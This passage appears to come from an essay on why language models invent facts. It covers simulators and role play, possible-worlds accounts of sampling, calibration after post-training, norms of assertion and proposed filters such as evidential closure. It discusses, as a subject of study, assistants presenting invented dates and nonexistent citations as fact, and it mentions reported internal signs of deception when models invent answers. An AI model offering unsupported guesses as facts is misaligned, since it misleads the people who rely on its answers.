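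Most of the hallucinations that people complain about are cases of interpretational multiplicity, in which a fact is settled but the prompt doesn't state it. Pargeter's birthday is one such fact, so each continuation fills it in. Token probabilities don't distinguish this kind of multiplicity from the kind that concerns events that haven't happened yet. A probability of 0.5 for "rain" looks the same whether the rain has already started but the text hasn't mentioned it, or the weather is still to come.

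Reynolds and McDonell also built a writing tool on this idea, which displays the tree and lets a writer move between branches. Adaptive branching splits the text where the model's probabilities are spread out, rather than at fixed intervals. This avoids branching after "the capital of France is", where almost all the probability is on one token and the branches would be nearly identical. Branching is more useful when a character opens a letter, which could say almost anything. Only five people tested the tool, so the trial is weak evidence of its value to writers. The larger claim is that human imagination works similarly, and that people reading or writing fiction keep several continuations in mind.

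A base model generated the text of the essay *language ex machina*, while a person selected among the model's continuations in Loom, a branching editor, and occasionally made small edits. Most of the essay's links to further reading lead to addresses that do not exist. These links are hallucinations under the falsehood definition, but the multiverse account treats the essay as a document from a world in which somebody wrote those pages.

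### Simulators and role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. They take the term "simulator" from the pseudonymous writer janus and use it for the base model, the sampling procedure and the user interface together. They call the characters in the generated text "simulacra". The simulator relates to its simulacra as the laws of physics relate to the things they govern. The same laws govern accurate clocks and slow ones, so a slow clock is not a mistake in the laws. Similarly, a base model can generate an honest doctor in one text and a quack in the next. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, although its characters can appear to have both.

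A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by putting a short script before the user's first message. The script describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues it with what such an assistant would be likely to say next. Shanahan and colleagues find the comparison with an actor too definite, because an actor studies one role in advance. They prefer to describe the chatbot as a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. Each new line makes some of these characters less likely.

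The game of twenty questions illustrates this view. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object at the start, but the chatbot generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, so many objects remain possible throughout. If the user gives up, the chatbot names one of them. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers, which could not happen if the first object had been fixed from the beginning.

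The test does not show that every object was equally likely, since the model may have strongly favoured one from the start. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether anything inside the network represents the objects or the characters. They also mention that a simple way to make the chatbot commit to one object is to have it write the object down in a hidden monologue. Current models that reason in hidden text before they answer can do this if the software keeps that text in the prompt for later turns.

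Shanahan and colleagues instead describe false answers as role play. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it names France, the 2018 winners, as champions. In their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person speaking in 2018. When the training data contain no answer at all, they think a chatbot without fine-tuning will naturally invent one. They expect regenerated answers to vary widely if the model is inventing and very little if it is out of date. Some methods for detecting hallucination also use this idea.

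### The model and the assistant

The best-known statement of the view is a post of 9 December 2023 by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, which Walker reproduces in *Rudy Rucker and John Walker on Artificial Intelligence in the Roaring Twenties*. Karpathy wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs (large language models) do" and called them dream machines. In his account, the prompt starts a dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents shapes it, and the result is usually useful. People call it hallucination only when the dream is factually wrong, although the model is doing the same thing in both cases. Karpathy contrasted this with a search engine that returns the most similar document it has, word for word. Such an engine never makes anything up, but it has a "creativity problem" because it never produces anything new.

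The post then makes a concession that people who quote it often leave out. Karpathy distinguished the model from the assistant, a product such as ChatGPT, which has a language model at its centre but is a more complex system. Invention is the model's greatest feature, in his account, but it is a problem in the assistant, and developers should fix it. He listed several ways to do so:

- retrieving documents and adding them to the prompt
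- comparing several samples
- having the model reflect on its answer or check it in steps
- reading signs of uncertainty from the network's internal activity
- giving the model tools

Karpathy's use of "hallucination" fits none of the four definitions from the first section, because under each of them some output is not hallucination. If everything is hallucination, we need another word to distinguish an invented birthday for Pargeter from a correct one for Einstein. In practice, though, Karpathy's position is close to that of Kalai and colleagues, who also trace invention to the fitting of a base model to text and want assistants to invent less. They disagree mainly on whether to call the base model's inventions errors. Their remedies also differ, as Kalai and colleagues want to change how developers score models, while Karpathy mostly lists additions to the system around the model.

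### Truth at a world

"Sample of possible worlds" can be taken literally. Philosophers and linguists define a sentence's meaning as the set of possible worlds at which it is true, that is, the worlds it describes correctly. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) illustrates this with four worlds in which John has zero, one, two or three cats. "John has at least two cats" is true at the last two. The meaning of a longer text is the set of worlds at which all its sentences are true, so each sentence that adds information shrinks the set.

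A claim is necessary if it is true at all worlds and possible if it is true at some. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) uses these definitions in its treatment of uncertain speakers. "Ruth Pargeter was born on 3 July" is false at the actual world, because her birthday is 9 October, but it is possible because there are other worlds where she was born on 3 July.

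Much is true in a story that the story never states. In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), the philosopher David Lewis proposed, roughly, that a claim is true in a story if it is true in the worlds most like the actual one where somebody tells the story as known fact. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo because the map of London carries over from the actual world. But Inspector Lestrade has no particular blood type, because nothing in the stories or the actual world settles it. We can read a generated text in the same way, as fixing a few details, taking most of its background from the actual world, and leaving the rest open.

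The sampling view then has a formula. Merrill and colleagues write the probability of a text as an average over worlds. With a prompt included, it becomes

P(text | prompt) = Σ_w P(w | prompt) × P(text | w)

where w is a world and Σ_w means that we add up the products for all worlds. This describes a procedure in two steps. First draw a world, with a probability that depends on how well it fits the prompt. Then draw a text that somebody in that world might write. (Strictly, the second probability also depends on the prompt, because the text has to continue it.) A language model never carries out these steps separately. The claim is that its output has about the same distribution as if it did.

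Merrill and colleagues also proved that text probabilities can contain information about worlds. Their first theorem assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Once such a speaker has said that John has at least two cats, "John has at least one cat" is true in every world consistent with that statement, so the speaker is just as likely to say it next as to repeat the first sentence. In the reverse order the probabilities differ, because John has only one cat in some of the worlds consistent with the first statement. Comparing the probabilities therefore shows which sentences follow from which. A second theorem covers more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief.

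These theorems concern an ideal model that has learned its target distribution perfectly. Running the comparison on four-word sentences by counting how often they occur would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues suspected that the models of 2022 were not accurate enough at this for rare text.

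### An unknown birthday

Suppose the prompt asks for Pargeter's birthday and the training data contains no evidence about it. The worlds that fit the prompt fall into 365 groups, one for each date, and each group has a total probability of 1/365. A truthful writer answers "3 July" in every 3 July world and in no other. By the formula, that answer has a probability of 1/365 × 1 + 364/365 × 0, or about 0.27 per cent, and so does every other date.

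If we draw 3,650 answers, each date will come up about ten times, and anyone who sees the counts can tell that the model has no information. Even two answers are usually enough, because they will differ with a probability of 99.7 per cent. The distribution accurately represents the model's ignorance, but a reader who sees only one answer can't detect that ignorance, because "3 July" appears in the same form as the correct date for Einstein and the software doesn't show its probability of 0.27 per cent. Repeating the question doesn't help if the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, since a tiny preference for one date is enough to produce that date every time.

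In addition, Pargeter has a definite birthday in every world in the sum, and the ignorance consists in the date differing between worlds. A truthful and fully informed writer in any of these worlds would never write "I don't know". A sample can contain those words only if the model also represents writers who lack the information.

The formula explains why invented details tend to fit together. Once "3 July" is in the text, it acts as part of the prompt for the next token. By Bayes' rule, the weight of every world where Pargeter was born on 3 July is multiplied by 365, and the weight of every other world falls to zero. If the text later mentions her star sign, it should be Cancer. A model that filled in each detail independently would usually get this wrong. In a real example of such coherence, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One named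 a 2002 thesis on boosting and online algorithms, another a 2005 Harvard thesis on algebraic methods, and the third a 2007 MIT thesis on learning and playing games. None had the correct title or year, but each answer would suit a researcher in machine learning. The answers came from different models, so they are not samples from one distribution.

There is good evidence that repeated samples from base models reflect uncertainty. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that answer was right. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some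 with fewer than a billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument like the one Kalai and colleagues make about δ, in which pretraining removes any mismatch that a simple adjustment would correct. They add that the model can make the adjustment only if it can predict how its own answers will be distributed before it generates the first token.

This is the best experimental support for the sampling view, but it concerns averages over many questions and only the most common answer to each. It is also weak evidence about questions with very many equally likely answers. If a model spread its answers evenly over 365 dates, two or more of 50 samples would share a date 97 per cent of the time. The measured confidence would then be at least 2 in 50, or 4 per cent, although the chance of being right is 0.27 per cent.

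### Texts that describe no world

Strictly speaking, a language model samples descriptions of worlds rather than worlds. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the output "Paris" is by itself only a string of five letters, and the paper's formal model therefore links outputs to propositions about worlds and not to the worlds themselves. Even a consistent text fits a very large set of worlds, because a short biography of Pargeter, for example, leaves open the number of hairs on her head and nearly everything else. The view needs little revision to account for this, since its supporters can say that each sample describes a way things might be.

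Inconsistent texts are harder to accommodate. Suppose a generated biography says that Pargeter was born on 3 July and later, without explanation, that she celebrated her birthday in December. Taken literally, these sentences are not both true in any possible world, so the set of worlds is empty. An exact mixture of truthful writers would give such a text a probability of zero, yet language models do produce contradictions. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) describes each new token as giving access to several new possible worlds, and allows that these may seem incoherent compared with the actual one. That covers worlds that are merely odd, but not contradictory texts, which describe no possible world.

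Lewis faced the same difficulty with human fiction, because the Holmes stories put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another. He suggested counting as true whatever is true in all the consistent revisions closest to the original. Watson then has a wound, but its location is unsettled. The method works for a slip in a long story, but it is less useful when the contradiction is central to the text, as in a proof whose last line conflicts with its first.

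A mathematical mistake, such as the claim that 7 × 8 is 54, is false in every possible world, so it cannot be a sample of how things might have been. The same applies to a wrong count of the letter D in DEEPSEEK, if we hold the spelling fixed. If possible worlds are to explain anything in this view, such answers are errors, and the view can defend only claims that could have been true, such as claims about birthdays, quotations and events.

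### Worlds or authors

The formula is correct for almost any choice of w. For example, we could split the probability of a text according to the weather on the day somebody wrote it, then add the parts up again. So being able to write a model's output as a mixture over worlds is no evidence that worlds play any part in producing it. The view makes a substantial claim only if it also specifies how the model weights the worlds.

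In the version by Merrill and colleagues, w stands for what a speaker believes, and P(w) is the probability that a contributor to the training text has those beliefs. In their example, a two-sentence text about swinging swords long ago is more likely to come from a "world" where the speaker is the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók than from one where the speaker is reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit. These "worlds" differ in who is writing and why, though both speakers could live in the same world in the ordinary sense.

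This makes no difference for Pargeter's birthday, but it does for a popular misconception. Suppose 100 documents discuss some question, 70 of them repeat a myth, and the other 30 correct it by citing measurements. Someone who read all 100 might be 95 per cent sure that the myth is false. A model that sampled possible worlds using those probabilities would repeat the myth in 5 per cent of its answers, while one that sampled authors would repeat it in 70 per cent. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the next document, which favours the 70 per cent rate unless the prompt indicates a careful writer.

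Prompts with false assumptions raise a related problem. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". It has no factual completion because the elves don't exist. A supporter of the multiverse account can say that the prompt selects worlds where they do, and that the model then generates their names. A simpler explanation is that, in documents, people who begin a sentence like this almost always go on to give the names. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off and produce an admission of ignorance when its training data contain no such retractions.

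The two explanations predict different outputs when the prompt calls for an honest character. If the model is simulating an honest person in the actual world, that person should say they have never heard of the elves. If it is continuing a typical document, it should supply the names. Supporters can always reply that the honest person lives in a world where the elves exist, but this reply is compatible with every possible output, so it can't help predict which one the model will produce.

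A better reply is to include the author in w, so that each term in the sum specifies a state of the world, a writer and a kind of document. This fits Shanahan and colleagues' emphasis on characters, and it explains why a prompt that resembles a reference work can produce more accurate answers than one that resembles gossip. But it also makes the spread of the samples ambiguous. If 30 of 100 answers differ from the rest, the facts may be uncertain, or they may be clear and 30 per cent of the imagined writers misinformed.

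### Other programs that branch

Branching alone doesn't make something a generator of worlds. A chess program can score each legal move, turn the scores into probabilities, draw a move, and repeat from the new position. This also produces an enormous tree of continuations, but few people would find it illuminating to call the program a multiverse generator. The phrase may appeal when applied to language models partly because readers easily imagine a scene behind prose.

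Reynolds and McDonell's distinction is part of the answer. A chess position is complete, so the tree has only dynamic multiplicity. A sentence about a woman walking to her car leaves open both what happens next and much about the present. Poker is a closer comparison, because players cannot see each other's hands and have to consider many possible deals as well as many possible next moves. Sentences are also about something outside the text, whereas chess moves are only steps in a game. "Pargeter was born on 3 July" is true or false depending on when Pargeter was born.

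This answer shows why the idea of possible worlds suits language better than it suits chess. It doesn't show that the model keeps track of possible worlds, because the sentences would mean the same thing in English if a much cruder program had produced them. Evidence for that stronger claim has to come from the model's behaviour, such as whether its details fit together and whether the spread of its answers matches how often they are right.

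### Samples after post-training

Most people use assistants rather than base models, so it matters whether the account still applies after post-training. Shanahan and colleagues discuss only base models. They say that the effect of fine-tuning on the metaphor is unclear, and warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down.

One reply is that an assistant is still a simulator, but one that always plays the same part. The essay *janus simulators* describes ChatGPT this way, as a GPT model simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* instead emphasises how assistants differ from base models. It compares base models, whose output drifts between voices and personalities, to exquisite corpse, the Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or text after seeing only a fragment of it. Fine-tuned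 assistants keep to one role much more steadily. The two descriptions are compatible, since a model can keep to one role and still be simulating a character. Neither settles whether the spread of that character's answers still reflects what the training data leave open.

When Nakkiran and colleagues applied their method to post-trained models, they found that many were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained on example conversations were better calibrated than a version trained further on raters' preferences between pairs of responses. This fits their theory, because training on examples minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, while training on preferences does not.

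*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found the same pattern in six models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but increased calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. The chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, added another 2.7 points to the calibration error. Agreement among an assistant's samples may therefore show what post-training favoured rather than what the evidence supports. This problem is separate from any loss of variety in the assistant's writing.

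Written reasoning is a problem for the sampling view too, even in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. A mathematical answer is the same in every possible world, so the disagreement among the samples must come from the procedure, not from differences between worlds.

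Developers may be able to restore some of what post-training removes. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on artificial prompts that ask for draws from a mathematical distribution. One method trained the models on the correct probabilities for each next token, and the other trained them on sampled answers. With both methods, the models' output matched the requested distribution much more closely, including for kinds of distribution absent from training and for random choices expressed in ordinary language.

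This shows that post-trained models can learn to sample faithfully from a known distribution. Sampling is harder when the model is uncertain about a fact, because it has to derive the probabilities from its training instead of reading them in the prompt. An assistant that draws evenly from 365 dates on request could still answer "3 July" nine times out of ten when a user asks for Pargeter's birthday.

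## The view that the fault lies in the assertion

An assistant might invent the date 3 July for a novelist who needs a character's birthday, or for a neighbour who wants to send Ruth Pargeter a card. Only the neighbour has reason to complain. Some writers conclude that the fault lies in presenting the date as a known fact, not in inventing it. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that researchers already assume something similar when they describe hallucinations as falsehoods presented as facts. That description makes sense only if models present some outputs as facts and others as something else.

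### Fact, hypothesis, guess and fiction

Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker is doing with that content. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat, and you can't tell which from the words alone. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, someone testing a microphone in a windowless room says "It's raining". If it is raining outside, the speaker has said something true without asserting it.

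The facts determine whether an assertion, a conjecture or a guess is right, but the three differ in how much support the speaker needs. Someone who asserts a claim must be able to answer "How do you know that?" or else withdraw it. Someone who conjectures needs only some reason, and someone who guesses needs none. These standards don't apply to fiction, because a storyteller doesn't claim that the events happened. The table applies them to one sentence about Pargeter, whose real birthday is 9 October.

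| How the answer offers the date | What the speaker needs | What is wrong if the date is false |
|---|---|---|
| As fact: "She was born on 3 July" | An adequate answer to "How do you know?" | The claim is false, and the speaker should withdraw it |
| As hypothesis: "She may have been born on 3 July" | Some reason to favour that date | The hypothesis is false but may have been reasonable |
| As a guess: "At a guess, 3 July" | No reason | The guess is false |
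| As fiction: the birthday of a character in a story | A shared understanding that it is a story | Nothing |

A model without any information about Pargeter can't properly offer 3 July even as a hypothesis, because nothing favors that date over the other 364. Adding "may" to an invented date therefore doesn't justify offering it. If the prompt contained an invitation to her birthday party in early July, the same hypothesis would be reasonable.

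### The knowledge norm and its critics

The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed a strict standard for assertion, called the knowledge norm, under which one must assert something only if one knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion sets out the main arguments. One concerns the sentence "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining". Both halves could be true together, yet the sentence sounds absurd. The knowledge norm explains why. To assert the sentence properly, a speaker would have to know both halves. But if she knows the second half, it is true, so she doesn't know the first.

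Another argument concerns lotteries. Suppose a lottery with a million tickets has taken place, but nobody in the room has seen the result. Telling a friend "Your ticket did not win" seems improper, although the chance of being right is 99.9999 per cent. If this intuition is correct, no probability short of certainty is enough by itself to justify an assertion.

The knowledge norm is therefore stricter than the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose. If nothing is known about Pargeter's birthday, the statement that she was not born on 3 July is 99.7 per cent likely to be true. A model with a 90 per cent target should make that statement when asked. Under the knowledge norm, it should say only that 3 July is very unlikely.

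Critics find the norm too demanding. In one example, a customer in a café reads 4.35 from a clock that stopped days ago, and the time happens to be 4.35. The customer doesn't know the time but seems entitled to state it. In another, a woman tells a friend that she has a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just stolen it. Her claim is false but also seems proper, which counts against even the weaker rule that one must assert only truths. Defenders reply that such speakers break the norm but don't deserve blame.

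Jennifer Lackey argues that speakers need a rational basis for what they say, but don't need to know it or even believe it. Her example is a teacher who believes in creationism but tells her pupils that humans evolved from earlier species, because she recognises that the evidence favours evolution. Lackey's standard is easier to apply to a machine than one that requires knowledge or belief, since we can check what evidence supports an answer without deciding whether the machine believes it.

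These standards help with the lucky answer of 9 October, which the four definitions of hallucination treat differently. The truth rule permits it, but Williamson's and Lackey's standards forbid it as a flat statement because the model had no basis for the date. If the model instead copies 9 November from a mistaken but apparently reliable page, the truth rule and Williamson's standard forbid the answer, while Lackey's permits it.

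The right standard may also depend on the setting. A host who is fairly sure that a curry contains no cheese can say so to a guest who dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports that Herman Cappelen takes such variation as evidence that assertion is not a distinct kind of act. Even if he is right, the invented date would still be a fault, because a neighbour who asks for a birthday expects the answer to have some basis.

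### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, in a sense that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Liars pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it. Bullshitters, such as a student bluffing through a seminar, don't care whether what they say is true. We can set out the argument in steps:

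1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth.
2. Developers design ChatGPT to produce convincing, human-like text, and not to convey truths.
3. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they follow its design, so it still does not intend to convey truths.
4. A speaker that does not intend to convey truths is indifferent to the truth of what it says.
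5. ChatGPT's utterances are therefore bullshit, including the true ones.

Hicks and colleagues call this soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue more tentatively that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, because its function is to seem like an ordinary conversational partner. They reject "hallucination" because a language model perceives nothing and generates true and false statements by the same process. They also worry that the word encourages people to try to fix the model's inputs, as if the model had misperceived something.

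The second premise is more convincing for base models than for assistants, a distinction Karpathy also makes. Williams and Bayne cite an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that suitable fine-tuning can give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences. Rewarding correct answers makes training sensitive to truth. But when answers are graded only as right or wrong, a false answer scores no worse than "I don't know", so a narrower version of the charge of indifference still applies to assistants trained this way.

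Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts the comparison with bullshitters but finds a gap in the argument. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it may not be a speaker at all, so the first premise may not apply to it. Nobody is asking for silence when wind in the trees sounds like "shhh", or greeting anyone when stones on a beach happen to spell "hi".

Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning speakers or attitudes. A model engages in it when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a statement that it hasn't assessed for truth or falsity. The definition excludes responses to requests for fiction, and developers can fix the problem by adding a check before the answer appears. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT produced a detailed account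 of a mishap in the summer of 1992 that included photographers. A month later, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suggests that ChatGPT may have begun to check its answers, though training a model to question odd premises could produce the same change without a check.

Hicks and colleagues disagree that search solves the problem, arguing that a model with access to a database uses the retrieved text only to make its answers more convincing. Fisher accepts any real attempt at verification, even if the source is poor. Google's summary of the nonexistent *Encanto* sequel would presumably pass her test, because its content came from a web page. Her definition identifies unchecked answers, but an answer that passes her test may still be unreliable.

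Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, rejects the first premise. He argues that a bullshitter must have an ulterior motive, because an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. Frankfurt gives this some support when he writes of the bullshitter that "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). Hicks and colleagues answer that some of Frankfurt's examples lack this deception. Advertisers, for instance, hardly expect viewers to think they believe their own slogans.

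Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly, much as a compass helps us find geographic north by responding to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. This is a good reply to the claim that all of ChatGPT's output is bullshit, but it works only where the training text contains the relevant facts. The training text doesn't contain Pargeter's birthday, yet the model still produces a date.

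The word is also an accusation, and whether it is useful is a separate question. Routledge argues in a longer academic reply, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), that the word undermines efforts to teach students to use AI critically. Tigard's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025) also asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program and when it might not be.

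### Confabulation or shameless guesses

In psychology, "confabulation" means filling gaps in memory with invented details, without intending to deceive. Williams and Bayne prefer it to "hallucination". It avoids implying that a model perceives anything, and it suits inventions whose details fit together, such as the three false titles for Kalai's dissertation. But it suggests that a normally reliable memory has failed, whereas a model may never have had the missing fact. It also leaves open whether the answer should have been more tentative.

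In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes calling hallucinations "shameless guesses". He compares models to students taking a test. As a schoolboy he guessed on multiple-choice questions, but he never answered "John Smith" when he had to supply a name, though this would occasionally have been right. Almost no student would go further and make up a whole essay that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the cotton gin and cites a nonexistent history book. Embarrassment stops them, but a model feels none, and its training has rewarded even unlikely guesses when they were correct.

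Alexander originally called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", partly because researchers have reported internal signs of deception in models that are inventing an answer. Friends talked him out of the title because the model isn't concealing a better answer. He still thinks the model knows its guess is probably wrong. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten questions this, noting that people's brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when they believe both. An internal difference therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is aware of guessing.

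Pretraining punishes misplaced confidence, so Alexander's explanation of the cause needs a correction. His claim that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones describes right-or-wrong grading. In pretraining, if a model has no information about strangers' birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its average cross-entropy loss on those dates is about 5.9. If it instead puts 90 per cent on 3 July and spreads the rest evenly, the loss rises to about 8.2. But pretraining doesn't teach a model to tell the reader that a sampled date is a guess.

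The word "guess" in Alexander's term describes well how the date arises. But a guess is not a fault if the answer labels it as one, so the criticism lies in the word "shameless". On this point his term is better than "confabulation", because it identifies a gap between an answer's basis and its presentation.

Names can also affect whom people blame. *Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post recommending Alexander's essay, calls "hallucination" a marketing masterstroke because people often aren't responsible for their hallucinations, while someone is always responsible for bullshit or a shameless guess. But neither "bullshit" nor "shameless guess" specifies who is responsible, and a reader could easily blame the chatbot instead of the company that released it.

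### Evidential closure

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, proposes using a standard for assertion to filter a model's output. He starts from the fact that training text contains sentences but not the states of the world that make them true or false. He then proves that a model's most probable sentence can be false even if every sentence in its training text is true. He imagines two worlds that agree on everything in the training text but differ on whether a new sentence is true. The model would generate the same sentence in both worlds, and it would be false in one of them. This proves that hallucination is possible, but not how often it happens.

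Bouyamourn's remedy is evidential closure, which means that a model outputs only claims that are synonymous with claims for which it has evidence. Two sentences are synonymous, in his definition, if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. The procedure for enforcing closure, Learn-Babble-Prune, has three stages:

- **Learn:** the system collects a set of trusted sentences, for instance from an encyclopaedia, and adds their paraphrases.
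- **Babble:** the language model generates a candidate answer.
- **Prune:** the system prints the answer if it belongs to the set, and otherwise prints "I don't know".

If the evidence includes "Ruth Pargeter was born on 9 October", the system can print "Ruth Pargeter's birthday is 9 October" but not "Ruth Pargeter's birthday is 3 July". If the evidence instead gives the mistaken date of 9 November, the system will print that date. The filter therefore keeps the model's output faithful to the evidence but does not ensure that it is factual.

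Taken literally, the rule also forbids many true and useful statements. Even if the evidence gave Pargeter's exact birthday, the system could not print that she was born in October. That follows from the date but isn't synonymous with it, since it would also be true of any other October birthday. If one page gave her profession and another her birthday, the system could not combine them in a single sentence. Bouyamourn treats each sentence as describing one fact and leaves combinations to later work.

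The rule would also exclude the July hypothesis based on a party invitation, because the invitation makes that date plausible but doesn't state it. Forecasts, openly labelled guesses and fiction would fail too, unless the evidence already contained them. Bouyamourn acknowledges that a model can say only as much as it can verify, that strict factuality may be too demanding for some uses, and that reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence.

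Most of these problems would disappear if the filter accepted anything that follows from the evidence and applied only to statements that an answer presents as fact. Hypotheses would then need some supporting reason, guesses would need a label, and fiction would need neither. The system would have to identify whether each sentence is meant as fact, hypothesis, guess or fiction as well as check its content, and identifying this is difficult when the user's request is unclear.

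### Unclear requests, citations and disclaimers

Fisher treats the question about John Major and the pond as fact-seeking, but a comedy writer could type the same words. Under her definition, the invented story would be mindless bullshitting for a curious voter and harmless for the comedy writer, even though the prompts were identical. The assistant can avoid the problem by asking whether the user wants fact or fiction, or by saying at the start that the account is invented. Such a label is the better default when an ambiguous request concerns a real person, because it adds only one sentence for the comedy writer, while leaving it out may give the voter a false belief.

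A single answer can also contain several kinds of speech act. Suppose a user asks for bold research ideas, and the model suggests that people born in autumn are more likely to become surveyors, citing a journal article that doesn't exist. The suggestion is a hypothesis, which is what the user asked for. The citation is an assertion that the article was published, and it is what makes the hypothesis seem worth pursuing. The request for bold ideas therefore doesn't excuse the citation. An invented title would be acceptable if the user had asked for titles of articles that someone ought to write.

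Many chatbots display a general notice that answers may contain mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, a speaker who moves from a flat statement to "I think" or "Probably" retreats to a weaker claim. A notice under every answer looks like the same retreat, but it gives readers much less information. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct and well supported, while the other ten are invented and false. The notice is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone find the ten, because it appears under both Einstein's birthday and Pargeter's. If the notice led readers to treat every answer as a guess, nobody would be misled, but they could no longer rely on the 90 good answers. Labelling only the ten as guesses would solve both problems, if the system could identify them.

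### Who makes the assertion

The view seems to require that somebody asserts the invented date. Williams and Bayne review four reasons to doubt that a chatbot can assert anything. It may not understand its words, it may have no beliefs or intentions, it may be unable to track what its listener thinks, and the norms of assertion may not apply to it.

Butlin and Viebahn defend a version of the last objection. They argue that norms apply only to something that others can sanction, and that a speaker can be sanctioned only if losing credibility is bad for it, as well as causing it to adjust. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after users report enough inaccurate readings by pressing a button. The complaints lead it to adjust but do it no harm, so it doesn't seem to assert the temperature. They see little reason to think that current chatbots differ from the thermometer in this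 respect.

Perhaps the developer or the user asserts the content instead. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to the words of an eight-year-old girl whose father has sent her to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne accept that this has some appeal when a police department uses software to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for whatever the software writes. It works less well for a general chatbot, because nobody at the company decided to tell the neighbour that Pargeter was born on 3 July. Fintan Mallory proposes that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who makes assertions. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots and calculators as fundamentally alike.

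One proposal is that chatbots make proto-assertions. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day has partly developed some of the abilities that assertion requires. Chatbots also have some of these abilities, but in a different mix. This description is plausible, but it leaves open how strictly we should hold chatbots to the norms of assertion.

For the user's purposes, it may not matter whether the answer is a genuine assertion. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses "quasi-assertion", speech that resembles assertion but has no belief or intention behind it. When an airport loudspeaker announces a gate change, passengers can learn the new gate, or be misled about it, whether the voice belongs to an employee or a computer. The view can therefore hold even if the machine doesn't literally assert anything, as long as people reasonably treat its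 answers as assertions and act on them.

Responsibility still depends on how the answer is used. When *The New York Times* printed an AI tool's summary as a politician's own words, the newspaper made the assertion. A lawyer who files invented cases asserts to the court that they exist. The neighbour who asks a chatbot for Pargeter's birthday may be the first person to read the answer, in which case no human has vouched for it. The chatbot company's responsibility is then closer to that of a manufacturer whose thermometer displays a temperature even when its sensor is disconnected.

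## Where invented content comes from: memorisation, interpolation and extrapolation

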